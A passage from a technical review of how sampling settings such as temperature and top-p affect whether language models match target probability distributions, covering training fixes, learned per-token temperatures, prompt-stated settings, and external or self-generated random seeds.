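| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
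| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models did not sample well, but they were consistently better than the post-trained models. For OLMo-2 7B, whose developers published every intermediate version, the distance rose at each stage of post-training, from 0.24 to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44. More training did not by itself increase the distance. Qwen2.5-Coder, which continues next-token training from the Qwen2.5 base model on a very large amount of further text, had a distance of 0.17.

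The base models saw three worked examples in the prompt and the tuned models saw none, which weakens the comparison. Jang and colleagues dealt with this in another experiment by keeping the prompt the same and varying how much of the weight change from instruction tuning they applied. For Qwen2.5, the distance rose steadily from 0.20 with none of the change to 0.46 with all of it, and to 0.52 with 125% of it.

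The tuned models still contain the information about the target. Jang and colleagues tried eight ways of asking GPT-4o for a single draw, including a warning about its bias and a step-by-step sampling procedure, and the average distance from the target stayed between 0.43 and 0.52. When they asked it to write out the probabilities, or to list 20 example draws in one reply, the distance was 0.03. For five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the distance was more than 0.2 in 21 of 25 plain sampling tests, and at most 0.05 when the models listed examples.

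Writing out a distribution stated in the prompt requires little more than copying, so this result alone is weak evidence of deeper knowledge. The lists also weren't really samples, because their order was almost the same in every reply. A better test used 100 questions from American opinion surveys and left the answer frequencies out of the prompt. GPT-4o's average distance from the real survey results was 0.22 when it estimated the frequencies directly and 0.46 when it answered as 100 different people, with one call per person.

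Changing the sampling settings improved the simulated respondents only slightly. On 13 of these questions, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 lowered the distance from 0.479 to 0.463, and no value of top-p lowered it by more than 0.007. Shuffling the answer options and rephrasing the question between calls lowered it by 0.106. These changes alter the network's input, so they can reduce an error that the sampler cannot.

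A model can describe a target distribution correctly without sampling from it, so its description can be a poor guide to its own output. GPT-4o correctly described the target as 70 per cent A and 30 per cent B, but it always answered A. If a user had asked how often it would answer A and it had repeated the target, it would have been off by 30 percentage points, an error that has nothing to do with a hidden temperature.

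### When the logits improve

Training can correct much of the logit error. Arabi and colleagues generated 64 responses to each prompt at T = 1 and scored each one by whether its outcome was too rare or too common among the others:

$$A_i = 2\big(r(x_i) - \hat p_{-i}(x_i)\big)$$

Here *x*ᵢ is the outcome of response *i*, *r*(*x*ᵢ) is its target probability, and *p̂*₋ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) is its share of the other 63 responses. If the target probability of heads is 0.005 and 40 of the other 63 responses are "Heads", a response of "Heads" scores about −1.26, and training makes it less likely. If all 64 responses shared one score for their overall match, the network would learn nothing, because the training method subtracts the group's average from each response's score.

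Arabi and colleagues calculated the model's distribution exactly from its log-probabilities for 27 targets it had trained on, each with at most 12 outcomes. Training reduced the median total variation distance between the model's distribution and the target from 0.37 to 0.09. On the 100 targets from unfamiliar families, training removed 36 per cent of the excess distance, while choosing the best temperature for each target removed 19 per cent.

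As the logits get closer to the target, the same change of settings accounts for a larger share of the error. The table illustrates this with distances from a uniform choice among the ten digits, calculated from Qwen3-8B's first-token probabilities with no truncation.

| Model | T = 0.6 | T = 1 | Share of the error at 0.6 due to temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, post-trained | 0.80 | 0.77 | 3% |
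| Qwen3-8B, base | 0.19 | 0.12 | 35% |

Almost all of the post-trained model's error at Qwen's recommended temperature of 0.6 was already present at T = 1. For the base model, more than a third of the error at 0.6 comes from the temperature. If the logits were perfect, any error would come from the settings, though temperature would cause none if the target were uniform.

Most targets are not uniform. For example, Arabi and colleagues trained on the number of attempts until the first success, when each attempt succeeds with probability 0.551. A network whose output matched this target exactly at T = 1 would be 0.19 from it at T = 0.6 and 0.25 from it at T = 2. At T = 1, a top-p of 0.95 would by itself cause an error of 0.04, because it removes every answer above four. These three figures are calculated. After training, the median excess distance for targets of this type was 0.05 at T = 1.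 For such a model, changing to a commonly recommended temperature could cause several times as much error as all the remaining faults in its logits.

Arabi and colleagues do not seem to have tested this. The sampling errors they report for their trained models are all at T = 1, the training temperature. They also ran the trained model greedily on a general knowledge test, but that measures whether its answers are correct, not how often it gives each one. The calculations for perfect logits can't show how a real trained model would behave, because errors can cancel, as they do for the trained coin at T = 0.6. Sampling the same model at T = 0.6 and T = 2 would measure this directly, and the main training run took only about an hour on one graphics processor.

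## Designs that give the model its settings or remove the need for them

Training can bring a network's logits close to a target distribution, but an operator can undo much of this by changing the temperature. Developers could avoid the problem by having the model choose its own settings, by stating the settings in the prompt, or by taking the randomness from a source other than the sampler.

### Predicting a temperature for each token

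*The End of Manual Decoding* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoDeco, which adds two small networks, called heads, to an existing language model. At every token, the temperature head predicts a temperature from the output of the model's last layer, and the top-p head predicts a value of p from that output and the predicted temperature. The system applies both values to the logits before it draws the token.

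Nobody knows the ideal temperature for a given token, so Wang and colleagues had no correct values to train the heads on. They used the ordinary next-token loss instead, which is lower when the heads' settings give a higher probability to the token that comes next in the training text. This works for temperature because a small change in T changes every probability a little. It fails for ordinary top-p because a small change in p usually has no effect and occasionally adds or removes a whole token, so the loss doesn't indicate which way to adjust p.

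During training, Wang and colleagues therefore replaced the sharp cut-off with a smooth one. They sorted the tokens from most to least probable, wrote *c*ᵢ for the running total up to and including token *i*, and multiplied each probability by

$$m_i = e^{-\alpha \max(0,\; c_i - p)}$$

with α = 30, before rescaling. In the train example at T = 1, the running totals are 0.6, 0.9 and 1. With p = 0.75, "late" keeps its full weight, while the weight of "full" falls to 0.011 and that of "empty" to 0.0006. An ordinary top-p of 0.75 would keep "full", because the total reaches 0.75 only when "full" is included, so the smooth rule is somewhat stricter than the one it replaces.

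Wang and colleagues sampled solutions to mathematics problems from four open-weight models and filtered them to make the training texts. They kept the models' weights fixed and trained only the heads, for about 400 steps. For the temperature head, minimising this loss amounts to doing Mikhaylovskiy's calculation of a text's most likely temperature separately for each context. The most likely temperature is 0 where the network's top token always matches the text. To keep the head from predicting temperatures that are too low, Wang and colleagues ignored a large random share of those positions, such as 60 per cent.

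The table gives average accuracy on four sets of competition mathematics problems, in per cent.

| Model | Greedy | T = 1, nothing discarded | AutoDeco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 46.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 30.6 | 34.8 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 52.3 | 56.1 | 56.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.5 | 56.6 | 58.1 |

Sampling at T = 1 is a weak baseline for reasoning models, whose developers often recommend lower temperatures. Wang and colleagues also compared AutoDeco with a stronger one, the best fixed temperature and top-p they could find by searching on the test questions. AutoDeco scored within a point of it without any search. The best fixed settings varied widely. Llama-Nemotron-8B did best at a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.9 on one mathematics competition, but at a temperature of 0.3 and a top-p of 0.6 on a set of difficult science questions.

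The heads also helped on science, general knowledge, coding and instruction-following tests, although they were trained only on mathematics. For three of the models, the average gain over T = 1 was between 0.8 and 3.4 points. Wang and colleagues report a gain of 4.4 points for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, but the four scores they list for that model give an average gain of 1.6.

Users can also influence the heads' predictions by asking for more or less randomness in the prompt. Before training for this, such requests only occasionally changed the predictions. Wang and colleagues then trained the heads to predict higher values after requests for diversity and lower values after requests for certainty. Over 100 questions, the average predicted temperature was 0.72 with no request, 0.61 after a request for low diversity and 0.82 after a request for high diversity. The predictions changed in the requested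 direction in at least 96 per cent of cases.

These changes are modest. By calculation, an option with an unmodified probability of 0.7 would have a probability of 0.76 at the usual average temperature and 0.80 after a request for low diversity. When a prompt demanded no randomness, the predicted temperature fell slightly instead of going to nearly 0, so such a request does not guarantee repeatable answers. Wang and colleagues left this feature out of the models they released.

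### One temperature for the whole prompt

*Read the Room Before Your Model Generates* (Kong and Lin, 2026) describes a system that chooses a temperature once per prompt. A small additional network uses the activity of Llama 3.1 8B at layer 16 of 32 to place the prompt among nine kinds of situation. Kong and Lin set a temperature for each kind by hand, from 0.3 for rigorous to 1.5 for playful, and the system blends these values according to where the prompt falls.

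On open-ended instructions, the system's answers won 30.0 per cent of comparisons, against 25.7 per cent for the best fixed temperature. In simulated social encounters, its small lead over a fixed temperature of 0.7 was not statistically significant. On school mathematics problems, it scored 65.3 per cent, against 77.2 per cent for greedy decoding. Its poorly chosen temperatures, which averaged 0.82, explain nearly all of that loss, since linear interpolation between the scores at fixed temperatures of 0.7 and 1 gives about 66 per cent at 0.82. "Rigorous" was the nearest situation for only 5 per cent of the problems.

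Both systems belong to an older line of work. Kong and Lin's history of it includes a 2020 method by Pei-Hsin Wang and colleagues that learned a separate temperature for each word in the vocabulary. In 2024, Shimao Zhang and colleagues computed the temperature from how spread out the probabilities were, and Dhuliawala and colleagues trained a model component to predict it.

### Whether the model knows the setting it predicts

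In all these systems, the text determines the temperature. If *g* is the component that predicts the settings, the next-token distribution is

$$q = S\big(f(x),\, g(x)\big)$$

Two requests with the same prompt then have the same next-token distribution, as well as the same logits. Anyone with a copy of the whole system can compute that distribution in full, and there is less room to argue about which distribution is the model's own. The answer distribution is as hard to compute as before.

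AutoDeco gives the network itself less information about its settings. The heads read the last layer and pass their predictions to the sampler, so later positions receive the drawn token but not the predictions. Since Wang and colleagues kept the network's weights fixed, adding the heads doesn't change the logits for any text. If a user asks the model for its temperature, the network gives every possible first word of the reply the same score as it would without AutoDeco, and the heads affect only how the sampler draws from those scores.

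Kong and Lin's system reads layer 16, and the 16 layers after it could use the same information at later positions. A network could perhaps learn to report its temperature this way, but it would need training that theirs did not have.

*Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) trains the choice of temperature and the choice of tokens together, using the same reinforcement learning reward. Wang and colleagues suspect that precise control requires this joint training. Joint training also makes the temperature harder to interpret, because doubling both the logits and the predicted temperature leaves every probability unchanged. Knowing the temperature alone would then reveal little about how varied the output is.

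When a model sets its temperature through a tool call, later tokens can depend on the chosen value if the request stays in the text. Parhar (2025), in *Getting an LLM to Set Its Own Temperature*, demonstrates ThermoAsk, in which Qwen2.5-7B pauses mid-reply to request a new temperature. It can work out a sum at a low temperature, then write a poem about the result at a higher one. Parhar published no measurements, so whether this improves replies or self-reports is an open question.

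Parhar also suggests an infinite temperature for picking a random number from 1 to 20. This works only if the sampler first removes all tokens except those 20 numbers, as Parhar did for the illustration. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and none removed, the chance of drawing one of the 20 numbers would be 1 in 10,000.

An operator can override any of these choices. With an open-weight model, the operator can remove AutoDeco's heads or feed the adjusted logits to a second sampler. Successive temperatures multiply, so if the serving software still divides the logits by 0.7, a predicted temperature of 0.72 becomes an effective temperature of about 0.50. The network's input contains no evidence of this at the first token.

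### Stating the settings in the prompt

An operator can also write the temperature into the prompt. For a choice between two tokens, the network could then adjust its log-odds to compensate. For example, it could give "red" a probability of 0.60 before temperature is applied to get 0.7 at T = 0.5. The network has little opportunity to learn this correction from ordinary text, but a developer could teach it by sampling at many temperatures during training and stating the true one each time.

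Evidence about untrained models is scarcer. Naphade and colleagues told models that their replies would be sampled at temperature 0, but the study's scores don't measure how much this information helped. A direct test would vary the stated temperature and the real one independently. If stating the temperature helps only when the statement is true, the model is correcting for the temperature. If a false statement helps just as much, the words themselves are affecting the output, as "crazy" affected the verdicts in the elephant test.

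A developer or a user can tell the model its temperature, but the network has no direct way to check the statement against the sampler. A statement that was true when a developer wrote the prompt may become false if a colleague later changes the temperature in the request. It may also be false from the start, as when a developer sends a temperature of 0 to a service that ignores it.

Relying on a false statement of the sampling settings can distort the output more than having no statement. Suppose the target probability of "red" is 0.7, and the prompt gives the temperature as 2 but the sampler runs at 0.5. A network that corrects for a temperature of 2 gives "red" a probability of 0.84, which the sampler sharpens to 0.97. Without the correction, the sampler would have produced "red" with a probability of 0.84, which is closer to the target.

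A long reply can reveal that the prompt states the wrong temperature, though its first token cannot. Suppose that 19 in 20 stated temperatures are correct, and a prompt gives the temperature as 0.5 when it is really 1. If each position offers two options with unmodified probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, a reader who knows those probabilities would need about 45 positions, on average, before the stated temperature seemed as likely to be wrong as right (calculated).

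Software could make the stated settings more reliable by copying the sampler's actual values into the prompt on every request. The model would still need a way to distinguish the software's line from one that a user typed. Even values guaranteed to be correct would not be enough to forecast a long answer.

### Supplying the randomness from outside

The settings matter much less if the prompt supplies the randomness. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu and colleagues put a random number between 0 and 1 in the prompt and asked for a draw based on it. One prompt supplied 0.6394 and listed seven colours. Qwen3-32B divided the range into seven equal parts, found that the number fell in the fifth, and answered "purple", the fifth colour. To draw from a bell curve, it treated the supplied number as a fraction and looked up the value with that fraction of the curve's area below it.

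Given the number, only one answer is right. The network can therefore put nearly all its probability on that answer, and near-certainty is what temperature and truncation disturb least. Write *u* for the supplied number and *h* for the rule that turns it into an answer. The answer distribution over many requests is

$$m_s(a \mid x) = \sum_u P(u)\, P_s(a \mid x, u) \;\approx\; P\big(h(u) = a\big)$$

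where the approximation holds if the model nearly always follows the rule. The settings *s* do not appear on the right-hand side. To answer "red" with probability 0.7, the model says "red" whenever *u* is below 0.7. Even greedy decoding then gives a 70 to 30 split, which it can never do when the model has to choose for itself.

High temperatures can still cause mistakes in the working. Suppose the calculation takes 100 tokens, and at each one the network gives the right token a probability of 0.999 and one wrong alternative has the rest. The chance of making no mistakes is 90 per cent at T = 1 and over 99.9 per cent at T = 0.5, but only 4 per cent at T = 2. A top-p of 0.95 would prevent these mistakes at all three temperatures, because the right token's probability is above 0.95 at each (calculated).

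Success depends on the size of the model and the difficulty of the rule. Gu and colleagues tested six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Those with at least 4 billion passed the statistical test for uniform digits, and those with at least 8 billion also passed the test for the bell curve. The four models that passed the digit test had the same p-value on it, 0.23, as expected if they all converted the same supplied numbers correctly. Without supplied numbers, the models failed these tests at every setting.

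In a harder version, Gu and colleagues gave models the code of a random number generator and a starting seed, and had them work through the code without running it. For digits, Qwen3-8B matched the generator's real output 97.5 per cent of the time, and Qwen3-1.7B only 21.3 per cent. Qwen3-8B's 2.5 per cent error rate can shift the distribution by at most 0.025 in total variation distance. Models struggled when the code had to sample from a bell curve, because it generates two random numbers in succession and the second requires multiplying very large numbers. The method also takes long working to produce each digit.

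Running the code with a tool avoids the arithmetic but can bring back the original problem. Gemini models usually wrote code that set no seed, and the environment seems to have started from the same state each time, so separate requests repeated the same results. Telling the model to take the seed from the current time solved this for Gemini 3.0 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes didn't set the seed in its code, and requests sent at almost the same moment could still favour certain numbers. Gu and colleagues suggest giving models a sampling tool that keeps its state between calls.

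A supplied seed also makes self-prediction easier. GPT-4o could describe a 70 to 30 target while answering A every time. If each request came with a fresh random seed and the model reliably converted that seed into an answer, the description would correctly forecast its answers at any temperature. Within a single reply, the model can't distinguish a fresh seed from one that the operator sends every time, so the forecast depends on a trustworthy source of seeds instead of a trustworthy statement about the sampler.

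### Random strings the model writes itself

In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) prompt the model to write a random-looking string and then calculate its choice from that string, so it needs no outside source of randomness. A common method is to add up the characters' numerical codes, divide by the number of options, and take the remainder.

They tested this with 100 requests at a time, using each model's recommended temperature where it could be set. For a coin with a 70/30 split, GPT-4o's total variation distance from the target fell from 0.30 to 0.11, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 0.26 to 0.04. A real random number generator also scored 0.04 rather than zero, because 100 draws seldom match a target exactly. With nine unequal options, DeepSeek-R1's distance fell from 0.46 to 0.14, compared with 0.13 for the generator.

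The sampler draws the string, so its settings matter again, but a long string can make their effect small. Suppose the model has to choose fairly between two options based on whether the sum of the string's character codes is odd or even. Each code is independently odd with probability 0.7 before temperature is applied, and with probability *r* after. With *n* characters, each option's probability differs from ½ by ½(2*r* − 1)ⁿ, a special case of a bound that Misaki and Akiba prove.

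| Distance from a fair choice | Greedy | T = 0.25 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One character | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| 24 characters | 0.50 | 0.10 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

These figures are calculated, and real strings do worse the more predictable each character is from the ones before it. The figures suggest that a model using a long string could correctly forecast an even split without knowing its temperature, unless the temperature is very low. Under greedy decoding, the same prompt leads to the same string and the same choice, apart from numerical noise.

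Misaki and Akiba also had a model write 100 strings one after another at T = 0, and found that the strings became more complex when the model reasoned for longer. They conclude that a model can produce high-entropy strings without randomness in the sampler. But each new string differed from the earlier ones because the prompt listed them. Running the series again should produce the same 100 strings, so their complexity doesn't make them random.

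Gu and colleagues found that bias returned when models picked their own seeds for a random number generator, which seems to conflict with these results. The difference is probably due to how often the seeds repeat. A fixed calculation can't add randomness, so if a model picks the same seed in 60 per cent of its replies, it will give the same answer in at least 60 per cent of them. A 24-character string has many more plausible versions than a short number, so it should repeat less often.

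The model also has to use the whole string. With QwQ-32B, 947 of 1,000 strings began with "7". In 50 replies the model based its choice on the first character alone. The string began with "7" in 45 of those, and 43 of the 45 came out as tails. Longer strings aren't always better. With nine options, DeepSeek-R1's distance from the target was 0.45 with 8 characters, 0.14 with about 24 and 0.26 with about 140. Misaki and Akiba attribute the increase at the longest length to arithmetic errors.

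Supplying a new random string with each request also helped, but less than self-written strings when the target distribution was uneven, perhaps because models write strings that are easier for them to use. Supplied strings should still work better at very low temperatures, where a model's own strings barely vary.
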